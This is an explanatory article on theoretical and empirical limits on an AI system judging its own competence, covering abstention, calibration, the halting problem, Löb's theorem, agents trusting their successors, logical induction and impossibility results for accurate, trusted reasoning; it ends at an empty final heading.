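# Theoretical limits on an AI system judging the edge of its own competence

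## What it means to know where one's competence ends

An AI system's *edge of competence* is the boundary between the inputs it would answer correctly and those it would answer incorrectly. People who rely on a system would like it to recognise that boundary by itself, so that it admits ignorance exactly when its answer would be wrong. Whether any system can do this reliably is partly a mathematical question, with roots in the logic of the 1930s. It is also an empirical question about the systems now in use, above all large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

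Human professionals face the same problem. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, describes a general practitioner whose patient has ambiguous symptoms. The doctor can risk a diagnosis, which may be catastrophically wrong, or refer the patient to a specialist, which costs time and money. Engineers call the second choice the reject option, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces its theory to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived the best rule for trading errors against rejections. A system *abstains* when it outputs "I don't know" instead of an answer. It *defers* when it also passes the decision to a person or another system, as the doctor does.

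### Soundness and coverage

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) gives the simplest model of such a system, a function that takes a yes-or-no question and returns Yes, No or Abstain. It does not matter whether the system is a neural network or a set of hand-written rules. The system is *sound* if every Yes and every No it returns is correct; some papers call such a system "accurate", "trustworthy" or "hallucination-free". It *covers* a set of questions if it returns Yes or No on all of them.

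Soundness alone is trivial, since a one-line program that prints "I don't know" for every input is never wrong, but it is useless. Soundness becomes hard only when combined with coverage, which is how large a class of questions the system answers. For some classes, no program can answer every question and stay sound. A system that misjudges the edge of its competence may abstain where its answer would have been right, or it may commit a *confident error*, a wrong answer given where it could have abstained.

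Few practical systems are perfectly sound, so engineers work with degrees. In the standard set-up, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) lays out, one function produces an answer and another decides whether to release it, usually by comparing an uncertainty score with a threshold. Coverage is then the share of inputs that get an answer, and *selective risk* is, in the simplest case, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the two in a single score. If a system faces N questions, answers C of them correctly and E wrongly, and abstains on the rest, its utility is

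U = ((1 − τ)C − τE) / N,

where τ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how bad an error is. At τ = 0.8 a right answer earns 0.2 and a wrong one costs 0.8, so answering pays only if the system is right on more than 80% of the questions it takes. The system that always abstains has zero coverage and zero utility. Its selective risk is undefined, since it would be zero divided by zero.

### Three questions about one's own reliability

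For an AI system, knowing its limits can mean judging whether an answer it has already produced is right, predicting whether it will succeed at a task before attempting it, or judging whether it is reliable on a given kind of input.

For a system that always gives the same output to the same input, forecasting success and judging the finished answer are the same task. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models differ because they usually pick their words partly at random, so a question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 60% of its runs. Before a run, the best possible forecast is 60%. After the run, the answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence in it is 100% or 0%.

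A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and its target, where lower is better. The 60% forecast scores a perfect 0 against the model's true success rate, but against single answers it scores, on average, 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Yang and colleagues prove that this gap always equals the variance of correctness from run to run. A model that forecasts its own success rate perfectly will therefore look faulty to an examiner who checks it against one answer per question.

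Experiments also show a difference between predicting whether one can solve a problem and judging whether one's answer is right. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence as a percentage before they solved each problem, and again after showing them their own answers. Kale measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On mathematics problems, Sonnet's confidence scored 0.500 beforehand and 0.791 afterwards. On logic puzzles the order reversed, with 0.767 before and 0.695 after, though the margins of error overlap. Doing well at one task is therefore weak evidence about the other.

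To judge whether a system can handle a kind of input, designers often test instead whether the input resembles the training data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it meets in use. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular detectors of such shifts measure something else. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other, because it learned only the features that separate the two. An ambiguous picture of an ordinary dog can leave it unsure, although nothing about the input is foreign. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far the classifier's internal features for them lay from those for the training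 images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not locate the edge of competence. Some shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons, leave the correct label unchanged, and a good classifier may still get it right. The same classifier may also do badly on a kind of input it has seen thousands of times.

### Calibration and discrimination

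Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 95% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% to the other 40, of which 13 are right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at each confidence level | 70 of 100 at 70% | 57 of 60 at 95%; 13 of 40 at 32.5% |
| Calibrated? | Yes | Yes |
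| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Answers it can give with at most 5% errors | None | 60, with 3 errors |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and both systems are perfectly calibrated. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and A has none because it gives every answer the same confidence. Of the 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, B gives the right answer more confidence in 1,539, equal confidence in 522 and less in 39, so its AUROC is 0.86.

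A user who can tolerate 5% errors has to reject all of A's answers, because A's confidence doesn't indicate which ones to drop; 60 of them picked at random would contain about 18 errors. With B, the user can keep the 60 confident answers and drop the rest. At τ = 0.8 this gives B a utility of 0.09, while A would score −0.10 by answering everything and can do no better than zero, by answering nothing. Only B's confidence gives any information about where its competence ends, and even that information is rough. The kept answers include three wrong ones, and the dropped answers include 13 right ones, nearly a fifth of all B got right.

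The example is artificial, but the difference it illustrates also occurs in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence in language models: the model's stated confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers, and its internal activations. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about the same for all three, between 0.036 and 0.043. Yet agreement among answers had more than twice the *resolution* of stated confidence. Resolution is the amount by which a forecaster's Brier score improves when its forecasts vary with the actual success rate (0 for System A, 0.09 for System B). The comparison is imperfect because the pooled figures for different signals come from different sets of questions.

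Better calibration measures alone cannot close the gap either. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster does at least as well on every previously known calibration measure if it replaces each forecast with the average of all its forecasts, which would turn it into System A.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that was well calibrated but weak at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. It was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71, near the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range that they found in the literature on factual questions. To bring its errors down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

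### Programs, proofs and the halting problem

The impossibility theorems in this field treat an AI system as a program, which is a finite string of symbols. All programs can therefore be listed in order and numbered, and a program can take another program, or itself, as input. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* explains, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single universal machine can run any program given to it as input.

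A set is *decidable* if some program always stops and reports correctly whether a given item belongs to it. It is *computably enumerable* if some program can list its members one by one. Every member eventually appears on the list, but if an item has not appeared yet, there may be no way to tell whether it ever will. If programs can list both the members and the non-members, the set is decidable, because every item eventually appears on one of the two lists.

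The programs that eventually stop form a computably enumerable set, because one can run all programs in turns and list each one as it finishes. No program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof. Suppose a program H always determined correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then build a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to check whether p halts when given p itself as input. If H outputs yes, q enters an endless loop; if H outputs no, q stops at once. When q is run on itself, it stops exactly when H outputs that it does not, so H is wrong about q, which contradicts the assumption.

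This is a *diagonal argument*. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program as input, the diagonal holds the cases where a program is given itself as input, and q does the opposite of each program there. Hamkins and Nenu find neither the halting problem nor this argument in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit him with the proof. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book was the first to print the name "halting problem". Turing had proved that a closely related problem, whether a program ever prints a given symbol, is undecidable, and Hamkins and Nenu think it fair to give him qualified credit.

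The contradiction depends on H having to answer yes or no every time. If H may also abstain, it can do so on q and remain sound. Engineers have built tools on this principle. In *Proving Program Termination*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko require that a tool's verdicts on whether programs finish always be correct, but let it return "unknown".

Later arguments also need the notion of proof. A *formal theory* consists of axioms and rules of inference that a program can check. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A program can go through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and keep those that are proofs, so the theorems of a formal theory are computably enumerable.

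The halting problem also limits what can be proved. If a theory that proves only true statements about programs could settle whether every program halts on every input, one could decide the halting problem by listing the theory's theorems until the relevant one appeared. This is impossible, so any such theory must leave some cases open, which is a version of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Such a theory resembles a sound system with partial coverage, except that in an open case the search for a proof runs forever instead of returning "I don't know".

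### Every input and most inputs

The diagonal argument establishes a *worst-case* claim, that every program fails on some input. An *average-case* claim concerns how often a program fails when inputs arrive with given frequencies. Even for the halting problem, a program that must fail on some input may fail very rarely.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied a common model of a computer, a machine that moves a reading head along a tape with a left end but no right end. They found a fast procedure that settles the halting problem for almost all programs on this machine, with the share approaching 100% as programs grow. Until a typical program repeats an internal state, its head moves like a random walker, which sooner or later steps off the end of the tape. The procedure therefore only has to run the program briefly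 and check whether the head has left the tape.

The argument fails on a tape that is infinite in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) looked for a result that depends less on such details. They considered programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed amount longer than in any other language. For these languages, every algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer on a share of halting questions that does not shrink to zero as programs get longer. A claim about "most inputs" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies where the inputs come from.

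Most disputes about whether AI systems can know their limits depend on the difference between "no system can do this on every input" and "systems do this badly in practice". In 2024 Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli used a diagonal argument to conclude that language models will inevitably hallucinate, meaning that they will produce false answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this theorem but also proves that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of such errors can be made arbitrarily small, even though they persist on infinitely many inputs. It concludes that the data or the algorithm, not computability theory, explains errors in actual use. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) adds that a model can reply "I don't know", which would not normally count as a false answer.

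Both theorems hold, one about the worst case and the other about probabilities. The probabilistic theorem is reassuring, but its guarantee applies only while inputs keep arriving with the frequencies it assumes. A distribution shift or an adversary who chooses the inputs can make the rare failures common. Imamura states that his worst-case theorem gives no estimate of how often deployed systems err.

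The opposite inference, from poor performance to impossibility, is also invalid. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, is decidable, which means an algorithm can answer every question in it correctly. As Imamura notes, that doesn't guarantee that a given language model will. If the model gets such questions wrong, the cause is the model's own limitations, since no theorem rules out answering them all correctly.

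## Whether a system can prove its own reasoning sound

Some writers argue that a finite system cannot establish its own soundness because it would need a complete model of itself, which it has no room for. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) give a compact version of this regress argument in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They count an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a model that predicts it. Every process uses at least some minimum amount of computing resources, and the agent's resources are limited. If a process were aware of itself, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end. This infinite chain would require more resources than the agent has. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that no process is aware of itself and that every agent contains processes it is unaware of, though they class their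 proof as a sketch.

### A finite program can contain its own description

The chain is infinite only if each level of awareness needs a separate description. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem implies that one description can serve for all of them. Kleene proved that for any computable method of turning one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. A programmer can therefore write any program as if it had access to its own complete text.

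A program can print its own text if it has two parts, an instruction part and a data part that stores a copy of the instructions, called D. The program first writes out D in quotation marks, labelled as data, and then writes out D again without the quotation marks. The first copy reproduces the data part and the second reproduces the instructions, so together they make up the whole program. Programmers call such a program a *quine*. Instead of printing its text, the program can examine it, for example to count its own instructions or to simulate its own first thousand steps.

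The regress occurs when a program tries to predict its final output by running a full copy of itself, since the copy would start another copy and none would ever finish. But describing a process is different from simulating it completely. Brcic and Yampolskiy specify that the model should be simpler than the process it models, so their definition of awareness does not require a complete simulation.

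### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems forbid

A system with a perfect copy of its own program may still be unable to prove that the program's conclusions are true. Let T be a formal theory that includes *Peano arithmetic*, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode sentences and proofs, so T can express "there is a proof of φ in T", written □φ. If ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent.

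Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, says that a consistent formal system T with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result. If T proves "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T also proves φ.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability in T. First, if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, T proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ. Third, T proves that if a sentence is provable, then its provability is also provable. The proof also uses Gödel's *diagonal lemma*, the counterpart of the recursion theorem for sentences. For any sentence φ, the lemma supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. Informally, L means "if I am provable, then φ".

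1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. T proves that line 1 is provable. Since provability is closed under deduction, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T proves □L → □□L, because what is provable is provably provable.
4. From lines 2 and 3, T proves □L → □φ.
5. Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. With line 4, it proves □L → φ.
6. Line 5 is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
7. From lines 5 and 6, T proves φ.

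Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥, a contradiction. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that the theory is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

Self-trust is a system's acceptance of the general principle that its conclusions are true. These theorems rule it out if the system has to prove the principle. T can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves, so these instances add nothing. T still proves all its theorems, and anyone can check the proofs. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can also prove that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than a million symbols, because that is a finite search. A stronger theory, such as T with the added axiom that T is sound, can prove that T is sound but cannot prove its own soundness.

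A theory's proof of its own consistency would not be good evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that says it is consistent. An examiner who saw such a proof from a theory like T could conclude that the theory was inconsistent.

### Trusting a successor

The restriction matters when an agent must use proofs to decide whether to rely on another agent that reasons the same way. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in the theory T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor with the same rule and theory. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe. But to approve the construction, it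 must prove that the successor's actions will be safe. To get from "T proves the action safe" to "the action is safe", the parent needs an instance of □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that instance only for actions it can already prove safe, a limit called the *Löbian obstacle*.

The parent could avoid the problem by working out all of the successor's actions in advance, but then the successor would add little. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) adopt Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that trust should not depend on such predictions, which they call the Vingean principle. The parent could instead use a stronger theory that proves T sound and give the successor only T. The successor must then build a successor with a still weaker theory, so the chain of trusted descendants eventually ends.

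A more elaborate construction extends the chain of trust indefinitely by using an endless series of theories. Each theory accepts the next one's proofs under a condition that it can check in any single case but cannot prove in general. In one version, the condition for the nth theory is that the number n does not encode a contradiction in standard set theory. The theories are consistent and do not get weaker along the series, so the agent can trust its successors. However, the first theory proves that some number does encode such a contradiction. The agent must therefore accept that set theory is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false and which hardly any mathematician believes.

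Critics reply that the agent never needed a proof that T is sound. Mathematicians rely on Peano arithmetic without having derived its soundness from its own axioms, and an agent could likewise act on any valid proof in T, whoever found it. This is correct about action. A designer can instruct the agent to accept any successor that acts only on proofs in T. But the judgement that T is reliable is then the designer's, and the instruction doesn't help the agent assess a successor that reasons differently, including one that reasons better. If the designer instead adds "T is sound" as an axiom, the agent reasons in a stronger theory, and it can vouch for successors that use T but not for those that use the stronger theory it now uses itself.

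### Knowing one's own code or knowing that one is right

Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove. In 1986 William Reinhardt proved a related result about what a machine can know, and Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof. "Knowledge" here has only a formal sense. Imagine asking a machine to list every sentence it knows, in the language of arithmetic with an extra symbol K, where Kφ means "I know φ". Because a program produces the list, the list is computably enumerable. Number all computably enumerable lists and write W(e) for list number e. Alexander makes five basic assumptions:

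- The machine knows every tautology, meaning every sentence that is true by its logical form alone.
- If it knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ.
- It knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
- It knows that the three conditions above hold of it.
- It is *factive*: everything it knows is true, so Kφ → φ.

No machine that meets the basic assumptions can know both that it is factive and what its own code is. To know that it is factive, the machine must know Kφ → φ for every φ. To know its own code, it must know, for some particular e, that Kφ holds exactly when φ is in W(e).

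1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence φ that arithmetic proves equivalent to "φ is not on W(e)".
2. The machine's knowledge is the list W(e), so Kφ holds exactly when φ is on the list, which is exactly when φ is false.
3. Suppose φ is false. Then the machine knows φ by line 2, so φ is true because the machine is factive. This is a contradiction, so φ is true.
4. Lines 1 to 3 rely only on arithmetic, on the machine's code and on one instance of factivity. The machine knows all of these.
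5. It knows the relevant tautology and can draw the conclusion, so it knows φ.
6. Therefore φ is on W(e). But then φ is false, which contradicts line 3.

The argument uses knowledge of factivity only at line 4. Without that knowledge, the argument ends at line 3, where φ is true but missing from the list. An outsider who knows the machine's code and knows that the machine is factive can prove φ, but the machine cannot.

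A machine can know that it is factive or know its own code, if each property is taken alone. Alexander builds a factive machine that knows it is factive. It knows exactly what follows from the basic assumptions and the axioms of arithmetic. To build a machine that knows its own code, he uses the recursion theorem to find a number e for which W(e) contains exactly the consequences of a theory that includes the statement "my knowledge is W(e)". That machine is factive but does not know that it is. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a machine can know both that it is factive and that it is some program, as long as it does not know which one.

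The machine that knows it is factive does not violate Löb's theorem. Löb's proof requires □ to be an arithmetical description of the system's own proofs, so that the diagonal lemma applies to it. For this machine, K is only a symbol, which it cannot connect to a particular program from what it knows. If it also knew its own code, it could make that connection, and the contradiction would follow.

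How much the theorem matters for real systems depends on its assumptions. Knowledge of every tautology and closure under deduction look the least realistic, since no physical system draws every consequence of what it accepts. However, the proof needs only one conclusion, drawn from a finite number of premises by an argument that fits in six lines. A system that held all the premises could escape the contradiction only by failing to follow that short argument. The theorem holds without the fourth assumption, that the machine knows the rules it satisfies, because the proof does not use it. Reinhardt's original version of this assumption also covered factivity, which, as Alexander points out, concealed how much the result depended on factivity.

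Current AI systems are plainly not factive, but dropping the factivity assumption makes matters worse. If a fallible machine with code e satisfies the other assumptions and believes both that it is factive and that its code is e, lines 4 and 5 still apply, so φ appears on its list. This can be verified in arithmetic by running the program until φ appears. The machine therefore accepts that φ is on the list. It also accepts φ itself, which amounts to the claim that φ is not on the list. It can deduce anything from this contradiction, so it ends up accepting every sentence.

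The assumption about code is easier to give up. Alexander notes that the machine's knowledge forms a fixed list only if nobody disturbs the machine while it produces the list, but a deployed system keeps receiving new information. A system could also know much about how it works without being able to identify its whole program. If a system does know its program, the natural belief to give up is that it is never wrong, and the proof still allows it to believe that it is usually right.

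### Probabilistic self-trust

The same diagonal sentences seem to cause less trouble for a system that assigns probabilities to sentences instead of accepting or rejecting them. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth, since it could then form a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a system to refer to its own probabilities without such a contradiction. They developed the idea at a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem when announcing it in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

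Their *reflection principle* is that if the probability P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system is certain that it does:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Suppose a sentence G means "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were 0.3, the system would be certain that P(G) is below 0.5 and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0. The only stable value is exactly 0.5. The principle then makes the system certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower interval around 0.5, but leaves it uncertain which side of 0.5 the value is on, and this small imprecision is enough to block the paradox.

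Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that probabilities satisfying the principle exist, but the proof gives no way to compute them. The resulting self-trust is also limited. The system is right about what its own probabilities are, to any desired precision, but the principle does not imply that those probabilities are at all accurate.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as the prices it sets each day for shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays one dollar if its sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process lists the theorems of a theory such as Peano arithmetic. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while keeping its possible losses bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm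 simulates the traders and looks for prices at which they can gain almost nothing.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities that no efficient trading program can exploit indefinitely, so any flaw that such a program could keep detecting disappears in the long run. Its beliefs about its own current probabilities become accurate for the same reason. If it is given a new sentence each day meaning "the inductor assigns this sentence a probability below 80% today", the probabilities it assigns to these sentences approach 80%.

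Trust in its future judgement takes more. One simple condition is that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the reasoner expects to have later. But a reasoner could meet this condition while expecting to go mad. It might give φ a probability of 50% today and be sure that tomorrow it will give 0% if φ is true and 100% if φ is false. The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

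P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass". If the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident in φ, its probability for φ on that supposition is already at least about 95%, even if φ now seems unlikely.

Taken literally, this formula is false. Let φ mean "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". On the supposition that the later probability is above 0.5, φ is certainly false, so its probability should be zero. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a weight w, which is 0 when the later probability is at most p, rises steadily to 1 as that probability reaches p + δ, and stays at 1 beyond that. With E for the reasoner's present expectation, and a value of 1 for φ if it is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is

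E(φ × w) ≳ p × E(w).

The reasoner can then trust its later opinions on the whole and still disagree with them about sentences designed to trip them up.

Gödel's limit applies to logical inductors in a milder form. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, a logical inductor over it becomes nearly certain by day n that no contradiction has a proof of up to f(n) symbols. But the probability it assigns to arithmetic being consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1. Similarly, if a program never stops but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, the inductor never becomes certain of it, although for any computable time limit, its probability that the program stops within that limit approaches 0.

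The self-trust theorem relates the reasoner's present beliefs to its later ones, and a separate theorem relates its beliefs to the truth. The second theorem covers efficiently generated series of decidable sentences. Among the sentences in such a series that the reasoner gives a probability near 80%, the share that are true settles at about 80%, if it settles at all. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where the share never settles. They arrange sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the sentences in a block have the same, unpredictable truth value. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence taken alone, but a reasoner partway through a huge block of true sentences will look badly calibrated.

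All these guarantees hold only in the long run and for efficiently generated series of questions, so they can't assure a user that a particular answer is right today. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists the drawbacks of its algorithm: it uses resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how soon its beliefs become good, and does not decide what to think about.

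Trusting one's later beliefs also differs from trusting one's later actions. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem, the logical obstacle to self-trust, does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to modify itself. Their agents act on whatever policy they would have committed to before making any observations. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and only its outward behaviour affects how well it does, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, leaving no later decision to trust. For an agent that decides case by case, their first proof also assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each choice that policy makes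 looks at least as good to the agent. This comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. They concede that it is a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" about the agent's own decisions, and go on to try finer-grained ones.

### Deriving a statement of one's own limits

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) makes a much stronger claim than Gödel or Löb. It argues that no finite system of symbols and rules can derive a statement of its own intrinsic limits. Buono concludes that if an AI system states that it has limitations, the statement must have come from people and not from the system's own reasoning.

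Peano arithmetic is a counterexample. The proof of Löb's theorem is elementary enough for a theory T of this kind to carry out itself, so T proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Put ⊥ for φ, and this becomes "if I can prove that I am consistent, I am inconsistent". Turned round, it is

¬□⊥ → ¬□(¬□⊥),

or "if I am consistent, I cannot prove it". This is a precise statement of one of T's own limits, and T derives it. Buono defines what a system generates autonomously as whatever its rules can derive, so by his own definition the result counts.

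T cannot prove the statement without the "if". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a theory that proves that some sentence is unprovable in it also proves its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules this out for any consistent theory of this kind, so no such theory can prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in it. This part of Buono's claim is right, but it has been known since 1931.

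The rest of Buono's argument depends on faulty steps. To prove that the result holds for all finite systems, he argues that a system that derived facts about itself would need a representation of itself, leading to an infinite hierarchy of levels. This repeats the regress argument and conflicts with the diagonal lemma, which he uses elsewhere in the paper to construct a self-referring sentence inside a finite system. He also asserts that a program can decide what is derivable because it can list all derivations, but the theorems of a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic are computably enumerable without being decidable.

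A system expressive enough for Buono's theorem can easily prove the limit that he says it cannot. His main example is the statement that the system contains a "frozen" term, which none of its rewriting rules can change. To verify this, one writes down the term, its derivation and the finite list of rules, and checks that no rule matches the term. Arithmetic can prove the outcome of any such finite check, so the system can derive the statement.

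## Questions that a trusted system must decline and its user can answer

By Löb's theorem, a system cannot prove in general that its own conclusions are true, but its users can still assume that they are. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use this difference to prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at once. The result depends heavily on how they define these three terms. The paper appeared at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing.

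An AI system, as defined here, takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains. It may make random choices along the way.

- The system is *accurate* if it is sound. If it makes random choices, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A set of people *trusts* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a mathematical proof, on testing or on both, and it may be false.
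- The system is a *human-level reasoner* if it has a nonzero chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

A system fails the last condition if a human can provably solve even one instance that the system can never solve. Alan Turing made a similar point in a 1947 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

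### A program that does the opposite

Let A be a system whose task is to decide whether a program is *well-behaved*, meaning that it stops on every input. Suppose first that A always stops and makes no random choices. As in the usual proof about the halting problem, a programmer can then write a program G that runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and stops at once otherwise. Either verdict would be false, so A must abstain if it is sound, and G then stops.

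The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes run forever. G now takes two inputs, a program P and a *trace* T, which is supposed to be a complete record of a run of A on P.

1. If T is not a valid record of A running on P, G returns 0.
2. If T is valid and ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the output with the word "Not" in front.
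3. In all other cases, G returns 0.

Checking a finite trace always finishes, even if A might not. The trace can also include any outcome of A's random choices, so the argument applies to every verdict that A has some chance of giving.

If A is sound, G is well-behaved. G runs another program only at line 2, after A has certified that program as well-behaved. Since A is sound, that program stops on every input, so G stops too.

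Suppose some run of A certified G, and let T* be the trace of that run. Given the pair (G, T*), G would run itself on the same pair and return the result with "Not" added to the front. Its output would have to equal that same output with an extra "Not", which is impossible. So if A is sound, it never certifies G. It also cannot output "not well-behaved", because that would be false, so it must abstain or run forever.

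Panigrahy and Sharan state that A never certifies G. They don't list soundness as a condition, but their proof depends on it. If an unsound A certified G, then G would call itself endlessly on the pair (G, T*) and produce no output, so there would be no contradiction. The theorem still holds because it concerns only accurate systems.

The proof that G is well-behaved is short and assumes nothing about A's reliability except that A is sound. Anyone who trusts A accepts that assumption and can solve an instance that A cannot, so A is not a human-level reasoner.

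### Time limits and harmful behaviour

The theorem also applies to decidable questions. Panigrahy and Sharan consider whether a program stops within T steps, which anyone can settle by running it for T steps. For any system A that makes no random choices, we can write a program D that runs A on the question of whether D will stop within T steps. If A outputs "does not stop in time", D stops at once; otherwise it loops forever. Apart from running A, D needs only a fixed number of steps, c.

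If A is sound, D does not stop within T steps. D can stop only if A gives the verdict that D will not stop in time, and a sound A gives that verdict only if it is true. This proof is equally short whether T is a thousand or a trillion. But if A gave the verdict within T − c steps, D would stop by the deadline and the verdict would be false. A must therefore abstain if it runs for at most T − c steps.

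A slower system can answer correctly. Suppose A simulates D for T steps, which takes A more than T steps. A finds that D does not stop within T steps and reports this. D stops only after the report, when more than T steps have passed, so the report is still true.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend these results to planning by treating each state of a computation as a position, each step as a move, and stopping as the goal. Finding a plan that reaches the goal is then the same as finding out whether the program stops.

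The result also extends to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is never entering a state that designers have labelled harmful. Let R be a program that runs A to check whether R is harmless. If A outputs "harmless", R enters a harmful state; otherwise it does something innocuous. A sound A cannot output "harmless" for R, so R is harmless, and a user who trusts A can prove it. The theorem assumes that A always stops and does not enter harmful states while running, since otherwise R could be harmful just because it runs A.

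In this case the user loses little when A abstains. R is harmless only because A does not certify it. A company that runs only certified programs would rightly reject R.

### Replacing soundness with calibration

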